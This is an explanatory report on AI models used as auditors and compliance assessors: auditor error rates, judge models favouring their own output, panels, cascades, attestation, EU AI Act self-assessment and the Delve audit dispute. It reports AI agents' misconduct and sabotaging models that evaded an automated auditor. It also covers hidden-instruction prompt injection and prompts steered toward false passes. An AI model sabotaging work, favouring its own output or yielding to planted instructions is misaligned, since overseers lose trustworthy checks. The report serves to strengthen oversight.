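Innocent transcripts usually far outnumber those that contain misconduct, so an auditor with a false-alarm rate of only 5% can flag more innocent transcripts than guilty ones. Suppose an operator audits 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misconduct, with an auditor that catches 98% of it. The auditor correctly flags 98 of the 100 transcripts that contain misconduct, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones.

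share of flags that are right = 98 ÷ (98 + 495) ≈ 0.17

Only about one flag in six is right, although the auditor catches almost everything. The share depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common misconduct is among the transcripts:

| Transcripts with misconduct | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
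| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The 2% row is close to the rate of severe misrepresentation that Zhang found in real coding sessions. The proportions in MALT can't guide the choice of row, because METR sought out misconduct and says the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful base rate.

At a base rate of 1%, an operator that treated every flag as a fail would produce about five false fails for every correct one. Flags are better used to choose which transcripts people read. People would then have to read 593 transcripts instead of 10,000, and they can find evidence that an automated auditor misses. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an audit in which an automated auditor working alone identified only one of three sabotaging models. A person who read the transcripts with the most worrying scores found the evidence against the other two.

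Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An operator that knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of the transcripts, so the estimate is (0.0593 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05), which gives the correct 1%. If the operator wrongly believed that the false-alarm rate was 4%, the estimate would double to about 2%. Even a sample as large as the 1,014 MALT transcripts that people confirmed as innocent leaves an uncertainty of about 1.3 percentage points either way around a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is more than the 1% base rate in the example. The method therefore suits common misconduct much better than rare misconduct, unless the operator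 has many thousands of checked transcripts.

### Whether models favour their own output

METR's investigators had little choice but to use an OpenAI model to examine OpenAI's agents. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can be trusted to audit agents from the same company, but their pilot did not test this. Most of the existing evidence comes from models that grade answers. A model shows *self-preference* when it tends to rate its own output more highly than other judges do.

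The clearest result for recent models comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

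rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The bias is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average. If they place the answer fourth and its author places it third, the bias is 1. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding names is not a remedy. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

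This method rules out the possibility that the answers were better, but not that each model relied on the same assumptions when it wrote and when it judged. A model that wrongly treats a dose as safe will recommend it and then mark the recommendation as correct. An auditor that shares the agent's mistaken assumptions would be a problem even if it did not favor its own work.

A judge may also favour other models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older open-weight families and found that judges from each family gave that family's answers between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. A cruder method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, put the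 bias at 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for another family, Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers compared judges on the same answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both families.

Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for their own family. The judges predicted text from that family more easily, and the estimated preference shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

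Other studies found little or no favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, had leading models grade replies as acceptable or unacceptable and found no strong tendency for them to pass replies from their own model family more often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for any of three model families after accounting for differences in quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality across 20 models and found that more capable models were not reliably fairer. It relied on two other models to decide which answers were equally good.

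The format of the task might account for some of the disagreement, since ranking eight good answers leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a reply endangers a child. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges marked answers against strict criteria one at a time, much as an assessor model uses a compliance checklist. On two of its tests, the bias grew with the length of the answer. If the same is true of transcripts, agents' very long logs would be among the worst material for a related model to judge.

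### Reviewing one's own work in the same conversation

A model can also become more lenient because of where an action appears in its context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. Each action appeared either in a new conversation as material from a user or as the model's own earlier turn. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction.

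A model's bias toward its own work was strongest when it had just produced the action itself, and much weaker when researchers inserted someone else's work into its earlier turn. Telling a model that it had written the code had very little effect. A test on stored examples can therefore make an agent look like a better reviewer of its own work than it is. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

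Asking an agent at the end of a job whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor audit. Asking the same model in a fresh conversation is an easy but partial improvement, because judges in the medical study favoured their own answers even without a shared conversation. METR's analysis agents were not reviewing their own earlier turns either, and most of the transcripts came from a different OpenAI model. Their charitable readings may have come from the one-sided record, from similar training or from both. Auditing the same transcripts with models from several developers would help to separate these explanations.

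### Choosing an auditor

If Veldmark's document-collecting agent runs on an OpenAI model, its auditor has some reason to choose a model from another developer. The evidence of favouritism is mixed, but the precaution often takes little effort. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from several developers. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

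Choosing an auditor model from a different developer for independence can reduce accuracy, however. In METR's 2025 tests, GPT-5 was the best auditor, and auditors built on Claude did rather poorly, perhaps because METR had not adapted the prompt to them. If someone auditing OpenAI's agents at the time had switched to Claude for independence and kept that prompt, they would probably have missed more misconduct. Veldmark's auditor should therefore compare the candidate models on transcripts that people have already labelled, including some from the agent under review, and check whether each model misses more misconduct in transcripts from its own developer's agents.

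An auditing model from another developer will still read a log that Veldmark's agent largely wrote. If the agent noted that an applicant was satisfied after a phone call, and the log contains no record of the call itself, no auditor can tell from the log whether the note is true. The auditor would have to get the recording from the bank or ask the applicant.

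## Technical safeguards and how to test them

An operator can make a false pass harder to obtain, but no single safeguard prevents every way of getting one. For example, locking the prompt doesn't catch a false statement in Veldmark's file, and an operator can still rerun the assessment until it gets a pass even if evidence is required.

### Fixing the configuration in advance

*Preregistration* means committing to a procedure, in a dated record that others can check, before seeing any results. For a compliance assessment, the operator would commit to the prompt, the model, the settings, the number of runs and how to combine their results. This prevents the operator from reporting results selectively or changing the prompt's wording after a fail, and it takes very little effort.

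*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a template for research that uses language models. The template covers the exact prompt and settings, what counts as a valid answer, how to handle invalid ones, and a model-selection rule that an outsider could apply.

Operators need a rule for handling invalid answers, which can be common. The main judge in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* gave unreadable output for 7% to 16% of ordinary promotions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the software in one of its own experiments recorded any unreadable first answer as a vote for option A. The researchers had not kept the raw answers, so they could not tell how much this had affected their results. If an operator's software treats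 unreadable answers as passes, it will produce false passes that nobody could predict from the prompt. The log should therefore contain the model's full answer as well as the verdict.

A model's name may not be enough to identify it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used undated names for most of their models and warn that models called by the same names may give different verdicts later. One service they used sent their requests to a changing mix of providers. The operator should log the model's dated version where the developer offers one.

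Preregistration has a serious weakness here. As Thomas and colleagues point out, it normally works because the data do not exist yet, but anyone can try out a released model before registering. Veldmark could test 40 prompts in private and then register the one that gave a pass. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

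The researchers tested this with 11 configurations and 20 models on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers presumed that none were. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next model about 73% of the time. The threshold for a false finding was only three percentage points above the true value, so some of these findings may have disappeared on the next model by chance.

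A company with a product to launch can't wait for the next model, but a regulator could get a similar benefit by choosing the model after Veldmark registers its prompt. Neither approach would stop an openly lenient prompt, because a new model would probably follow the lenient instructions too, so someone still has to read the prompt.

### Converting files to what a person sees

To block hidden instructions, the operator can turn each page into an image and read it with text-recognition software. White text on a white background then never reaches the model. This method requires extra processing and introduces some recognition errors, especially in tables.

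The operator should also extract the text directly from the original file and compare it with the text visible on the page. Text that appears only in the direct extraction was invisible on the page, and discarding it without recording it would destroy any evidence of an attempt to cheat. Some differences are innocent, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person should review them before the operator accuses anyone.

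Converting a file can itself affect the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which offers ready-made tests for judge models, found that no model was robust to every kind of change. On two of its three benchmarks, models were least reliable when the formatting changed. An operator should therefore convert every supplier's file the same way.

Converting a document doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary visible type, and a reviewer may miss one on page 300. Defences against prompt injection have often become less effective once attackers adapted to them.

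### Leaving counts to ordinary code

Shergadwala recommends using code for everything it can check exactly and the model only for questions of meaning. Code can count the overrides in Veldmark's log or measure how long the support desk takes to reply, and persuasive wording has no effect on these results. However, someone has to write each check, and the supplier has to keep its records in a format that software can read.

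Code can count only what the log contains, so it will miss any refused overrides that Veldmark left out.

Conditional rules, of the form "if X happens, do Y", are also a problem because when Y is missing, a judge can't tell whether someone broke the rule or X never happened. Shergadwala left them out of the experiment for this reason, but many legal duties have this form. If Veldmark's log shows that no bank ever halted the system, it may be that no bank needed to or that no bank could. An auditor can settle this by asking a bank to try.

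### Asking for evidence behind each claim

Auditing standards offer a model for handling a supplier's claims because, as Wang explains, they require auditors to corroborate management's answers. An assessor model can help by listing each claim that would support a pass, along with any record that backs it up, such as a log or test result. The operator then treats claims without such records as unproven.

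This blocks keyword stuffing and false statements made during the conversation. Suppliers have to spend time collecting records, which is harder for small companies, and the operator has to check those records.

A list based on the supplier's claims will miss whatever the supplier left out. The operator should start from the rule and ask for evidence on each requirement. Article 14 requires a way to interrupt the system, so Veldmark would have to provide evidence of one even if its file never mentioned it. Forged or misleading records can still get through, particularly if they look official.

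Making the model quote the rule, which did not help in the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, is no substitute for evidence.

### Panels of several models

An operator can also ask several models and combine their verdicts. This helps less if the models often make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two judges passes a non-compliant product with probability *p*, and the operator passes a product only if both judges do. If their errors were independent, both would err with probability *p*², or 1% when *p* is 10%. In practice, judges tend to be wrong about the same products. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The correlation adds a second term:

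chance that both err = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, so adding the second judge reduces false passes from 10% to 6.4%. If *r* were 0, it would reduce them to 1%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between repeated runs of the same model, asked to choose the better of two responses. The table applies their correlations to judges that each err 10% of the time.

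| Judges | Correlation | Chance that both err |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Least similar pair in Kohli's panel | 0.16 | 2.4% |
| Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Most similar pair in Kohli's panel | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Two runs of the same MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 7.0% to 7.4% |
| Two runs of the same Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 9.5% to 9.7% |

Asking the same model again is therefore a poor safeguard, and adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

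effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

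Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. The panel included older models, such as GPT-4o, and the models on a compliance panel could be more or less correlated.

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. The most similar pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even across developers.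 One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An operator should measure the correlation between models' errors on cases that experts have already judged, instead of inferring it from who developed the models.

The operator also has to consider each judge's accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared errors. For example, two judges that each err 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, will both be wrong in 8.8% of cases, compared with 6.4% for two judges that each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.6.

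Requiring both judges to agree on a pass also increases false fails. If each wrongly fails 10% of compliant products, again with a correlation of 0.6, at least one of them will fail 13.6% of those products. If the operator instead accepts a pass from either judge, the false pass rate becomes 13.6%.

Panels of models should work better against reworded policies than against false statements of fact. When Weng and colleagues reworded a policy, the verdicts that changed were mostly different for each model, so a second model would often catch the error. A false statement of fact can mislead every model at once. In Balakavi's test on sales calls, each of the seven models missed at least 87% of the problems. For any two models, at least 74% of the problems were therefore missed by both, even if their errors overlapped as little as possible.

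### Cascades and human review

A *cascade* saves money by giving every case to a cheap judge and sending only the uncertain ones to a better judge. The cheap judge's verdict is final whenever its confidence is high, so a case manipulated to make it confidently wrong will never reach the better judge.

The cascade in Principle-Bench failed in this way on keyword-stuffed promotions, even though its first stage, the program that counted key phrases, sent 89% of the ordinary promotions to the language model.

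A better first stage may not be enough. Rao and Callison-Burch built cascades around two inexpensive models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The tasks included grading essays and chatbot replies. One model, Jev, was generally less confident when it was wrong, as a cascade requires. But when three language models judged 84 of the items Jev had most confidently got wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the errors are debatable.

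Cascades that started with Jev were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge when the second stage was one of those three models. Even that gain depended on choosing the confidence threshold with knowledge of the correct answers. The main benefit of these cascades was lower cost.

Sending uncertain cases to people creates a cascade whose second stage is human. People can question the supplier and may make different mistakes than the model, but they can't correct mistakes in cases they never see. The operator should therefore also send them a random sample of the cases the model confidently passed. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the model's, so that it doesn't influence them. Review is slow. The experts in AIReg-Bench needed about 20 minutes for a short excerpt.

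### A way to escalate

A model that can answer only "pass" or "fail" must choose one even if the evidence is missing or someone is pressing it for a particular answer. A third option, referring the case to a person, lets the model report the problem. Wang gave the models such an option in the accounting experiment, and most of them used it when the client hinted at a job.

This requires people to spend some time on false alarms, and how well it works depends heavily on the model, as the mixed responses to the partner's hint about promotion showed. Wang also warns that a user might remove a model's resistance to such offers with a simple prompt. The operator should therefore prevent users from changing the instructions and send escalations to someone who gains nothing from a pass.

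### Proving which assessment was run

A dishonest operator could register one prompt, use another and then falsify the log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prevent this with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter.

The auditor and the model's provider first check that the environment is running the agreed software. The auditor then sends the test and the provider sends the model, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and computes a *hash* of each input, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hardware then signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that links the hashes to the result. A public log stores the statement.

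Schnabl and colleagues designed this method for testing AI models on benchmarks, but it could also link a verdict to the assessor model, the prompt and Veldmark's file. A regulator could then confirm that nobody had swapped the model, edited the prompt or changed a fail to a pass.

The attestation doesn't show that the verdict is correct. A steered prompt would get a valid signature, and so would a file full of false claims. Veldmark could also run ten trials on an ordinary computer and use the sealed environment only for the version that passed. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

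The prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes and cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. Compression also reduced the model's accuracy on a knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. For a single compliance file, the delay and lower accuracy matter much more than the few extra dollars. The researchers expect graphics processors that support sealed environments to reduce the overhead to about five times.

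### A paired test

An operator can test its safeguards by giving the model several versions of the same non-compliant case. The verdict shouldn't change, because the facts are the same in every version. Veldmark's product would be a suitable case because the auditor already knows that a bank can't halt the system.

| Version | Instructions | File | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Neutral | States the facts | None |
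| Favourable framing | Ask whether the file describes measures for human oversight | Same as plain | None |
| Added claims | Neutral | Adds assurances about "effective oversight" | None |
| Challenge | Neutral | Same as plain | The product manager calls the fail too harsh but offers no new facts |

The auditor should run each version in a new conversation, with the same model, settings and safeguards. The auditor then counts *flips*, which are cases that fail in the plain version but pass in another.

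The test needs many non-compliant cases with different breaches. Experts should confirm that each case is still non-compliant after the additions, because a new sentence can change the facts as well as the tone. The auditor should also run the plain version twice, since some verdicts change between identical runs. The test should include some compliant cases too, because a model that failed everything would have no flipped verdicts but would be useless as an assessor.

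Suppose an auditor tests 66 non-compliant cases. In the plain version, the model correctly fails 60 and wrongly passes 6. The other runs give these invented results:

| Version | Fails that became passes, out of 60 | Passes that became fails, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, run again | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable framing | 9 | 1 |
| Added claims | 7 | 2 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 |

Favourable framing changed ten verdicts, nine of them to a pass. If framing made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is *McNemar's test*, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judge models. The result for added claims is less clear, because a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The auditor would need more cases to tell whether the claims had an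 effect.

The challenge produced no flips, but this doesn't show that the model is immune. If the true flip rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no flips in 60 cases would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

An auditor who saw no flips in 60 cases couldn't confidently rule out a true flip rate of about 5%. When there are no flips, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest rate that the test can't rule out.

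| Cases with no flips | Highest flip rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The cases must differ from one another. Running Veldmark's file 60 times would show how stable one verdict is, but not how the model treats other products. The same arithmetic applies to human review of confident passes. If reviewers check 60 out of 600 and find no mistakes, about 30 of the 600 could still be false passes.

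If three experts each spent 20 minutes on a file, as in AIReg-Bench, 66 files would take 66 hours of expert time and 300 files would take 300 hours. An operator could use the larger test only for products where a false pass would do serious harm.

The result applies only to the wordings the auditor tried, and a supplier may find a more effective one. The auditor should keep the test cases confidential so that nobody can tune a prompt or model to them. The auditor should also repeat the test whenever the operator changes the prompt or the model.

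## Who may run an AI-based audit and who answers for it

Every technical safeguard depends on someone who is willing to fail a bad product. If Veldmark chooses the assessor, writes its instructions and decides what to publish, nobody is responsible for doing that. Veldmark could register a lenient prompt in advance, build a panel from models that had already passed its product in private, and have sealed hardware sign the result. A bad product could pass this way even though the record of the assessment would be accurate.

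A supplier can get a non-compliant product passed just by choosing the right assessor. Suppose five outside firms offer assessments. Four of them wrongly pass 5% of non-compliant products, and the fifth wrongly passes 40%. A supplier that picked a firm at random would have a 12% chance of a false pass, but one that knows the firms' reputations will go to the fifth and have a 40% chance. Strict firms also lose customers to the lenient one, so standards can fall over time even if every firm runs its model as promised.

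### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on who assesses a high-risk system are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision with a short summary. The answer depends on what the system does:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body |
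| Other listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in products that certain other EU laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require |

The outside body is called a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments.

Veldmark sells credit-scoring software, so it assesses its own compliance. Under the procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks its design and development process. Article 43 has no rules about tools, so Veldmark could have a language model examine the documentation, using a prompt Veldmark chooses.

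The Act also requires providers to write the documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies, and to give authorities the information they need to check. Even honest documentation is therefore partly an argument that the system complies.

A provider keeps some control over the assessment even when a notified body carries it out, because it can usually choose any notified body it likes. One exception is that a public authority assesses biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities and for EU institutions. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, so it starts from much the same papers as a self-assessment. But it also keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards, which gives it more than one chance to notice a problem.

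None of this binds Veldmark yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the main reason for the first delay was that the technical standards companies need for their assessments were not ready. Until those standards arrive, a company that uses an assessor model has to rely on the Act's general wording, which leaves more room to steer the model's assessment through the prompt.

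Veldmark may even be able to avoid the assessment for some years. The requirements cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply. If Veldmark launches before December 2027 and then makes no significant design changes, the loan officers could still need a manager's approval for every override, and Veldmark would not have to assess the software against Article 14.

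The Omnibus left self-assessment for credit scoring in place. The Commission can later move the listed uses to outside assessment without a new act of Parliament, though Parliament or the Council can object. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Measurements of how often self-run models give false passes would be direct evidence on the first question.

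Whichever route applies, the provider takes responsibility for compliance under Article 47 of the Act when it draws up its declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. Veldmark could not transfer that responsibility to a model or, as far as the regulator is concerned, to the company that sold it the model. It might recover some of its losses from the seller, depending on their contract.

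### The Delve allegations

A dispute in the United States concerns what happens when it is unclear whether a firm is helping a supplier or auditing it. Delve, a start-up, sells software for obtaining security and privacy certifications. One of the most sought after is SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large customers often ask for one before they buy.

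In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that it gave clients ready-made records of board meetings and tests that had never happened (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer also alleged that over 99% of Delve's clients had recently gone through two audit firms, which approved reports without real checks.

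Part of the evidence is a leaked spreadsheet of clients' reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. In the 259 reports that covered controls over a period of time, the auditors' conclusions matched word for word, including a sentence with the same word missing.

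Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that clients can choose their own auditors. It described the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve gave a similar explanation for the resemblance between the reports.

The identical wording is weaker evidence than the numbers make it seem. Accountants give their opinions in a largely standard form, so honest reports on two well-run companies can share many sentences, and a mistake in a shared template would appear in every report that used it. The alleged timing would be much harder to explain. According to IANS, the accuser claims that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended, when no auditor could have known whether the controls would work throughout it. Dated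 drafts and the auditors' test records would be better evidence on this point than further comparisons of the text.

The allegations had consequences within weeks. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that the start-up programme Y Combinator quietly dropped Delve. Several clients announced that they were moving to competitors. In April, contractors filed five lawsuits against Mercor, an AI training company, over a data breach. One of the suits also seeks to hold Delve liable, according to *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026). ComplianceHub.Wiki identifies that suit as *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, in a federal court. None of this establishes that the allegations are true, because Y Combinator and the clients had reputations to protect and a complaint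 gives only the claimants' side.

The case is not evidence that anyone manipulated an assessor model. By DeepDelver's account, Delve's product contained almost no AI, and clients mostly clicked through forms that were already filled in. The exception was a chatbot, which flagged the evidence on the platform as insufficient more than half the time when DeepDelver used it. If that is accurate, the client finished the process despite a sensible warning from the only AI involved, and a better model would have made no difference because nobody had to act on its output.

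### Independence in practice

The American standards that DeepDelver cites require the auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance. The auditor must design the tests, evaluate the evidence and reach a conclusion, rather than adopt one written by the client or its software vendor. Delve relies on the same division of labour in its defence, saying that the auditors were responsible for the opinions. DeepDelver and Delve disagree about whether the auditors did that work.

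An assessor model could blur the division even if everyone involved were honest. Suppose Veldmark drafts its technical documentation with a vendor's software, and its outside auditor checks that documentation with a model and prompt bought from the same vendor. The auditor signs the report, but the vendor has helped write the evidence and has also supplied the means of checking it. The drafting software could easily come to produce whatever the assessor model rates highly, without anyone intending this.

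IANS suggests that a company ask whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it received any conclusions in draft, whether it has business ties to the software vendor, and how many clients it audits each year. These questions would expose many such arrangements. For an AI-based audit, a bank that buys Veldmark's software could also ask who wrote the prompt and who could see the verdict before deciding whether to release it.

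IANS also advises companies to pick five to ten security controls at random and check that the evidence for them exists. This is cheap, and it works well against wholesale fabrication. DeepDelver alleges that over half of the security measures on their company's public "trust page" were never implemented, and that the page was ready to publish before the company had done any work. If half of the items on a long list are false, the chance that five random checks find at least one is:

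1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

If 5% of the items are false, ten random checks have only a 40% chance of finding one. A supplier that lies about a single important control will usually get past a small random sample, so the checker should always include the most important controls. For Veldmark, that would be the control for halting the system.

IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could also face legal consequences. A bank that accepted Veldmark's pass without question would still have to deal with its own customers and regulator, even though it had no part in producing the certificate.

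### What audit standards require

Standards for financial audits leave responsibility with people, whatever tools they use. International Standard on Auditing 220, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, gives the partner who leads an audit overall responsibility for its quality. A partner who signs off on a model's mistaken finding of compliance is therefore still responsible for it. The standard's guidance also covers *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it.

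A model's summary of Veldmark's file is still evidence from Veldmark, not independent evidence, however carefully the auditor wrote the prompt. International Standard on Auditing 500 requires auditors to evaluate whether information from the audited company is reliable enough for their purpose, including whether it is accurate and complete. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

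Under International Standard on Auditing 230, audit records should allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its main conclusions. This test suits assessor models well. The standard is older than today's language models, so it does not list prompts or model versions, but an outsider could hardly understand an AI-based verdict without the prompt, the exact model, the evidence the model received and its full answer.

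Audit firms may not know whether their automated tools improve audits. In 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the country's six largest audit firms approve these tools, including those that use AI, and found that the firms did not formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality. It also published guidance on how auditors should document their use of AI.

These standards apply to audits of financial statements, so they offer a model for checking Veldmark against Article 14 but do not govern that check. The AI Act separately requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, but this requirement does not affect a self-assessment, which involves no notified body.

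### Audits of AI developers

Developers of the most powerful AI models will themselves soon face more outside audits. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Developers also accepted outside audits in the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

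Two developers already have outside assessors working with them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that six staff of the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

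These terms address one of the worst problems with self-assessment, that the assessed party can bury a bad result. They do less about the choice of assessor, since both companies decided whom to let in. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank cannot refuse them.

It is unclear whether any of these arrangements will restrict auditors' use of language models. Such restrictions matter because embedded assessors may have to leave most of the reading to models, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. A right of access to every transcript is less useful if the audited company's model selects which ones a person sees. A basic rule could require auditors to disclose which models they used and for what, keep the prompts and outputs, and have people read a random sample of the material the models classified as harmless.

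### The case for cheap assessment

Small companies have the strongest reason to want AI-based assessment. Whether or not DeepDelver's account is accurate about Delve, it describes pressures many of them would recognise. The writer's company accepted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. Delve's salespeople had promised about ten hours of work instead of hundreds. When the company mentioned a competitor, they cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included.

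For a company like Veldmark, the realistic alternative to an assessor model may be a questionnaire or a template that nobody reads closely. Even an imperfect model could detect that Veldmark's file doesn't explain how a bank can halt the system. The check would also be cheap to repeat, which matters because the AI Act requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. A company that updates its software every month could run a model on each release, then pay a lawyer when the model finds something new.

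The Omnibus may make such checks easier. It will let small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", submit their technical documentation on a simplified official form, which notified bodies must accept. A short form gives an assessor less detail, but a blank box is easier to notice than a paragraph missing from a 300-page file, and a fixed layout leaves less room for reassuring prose.

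### The case for a preliminary check only

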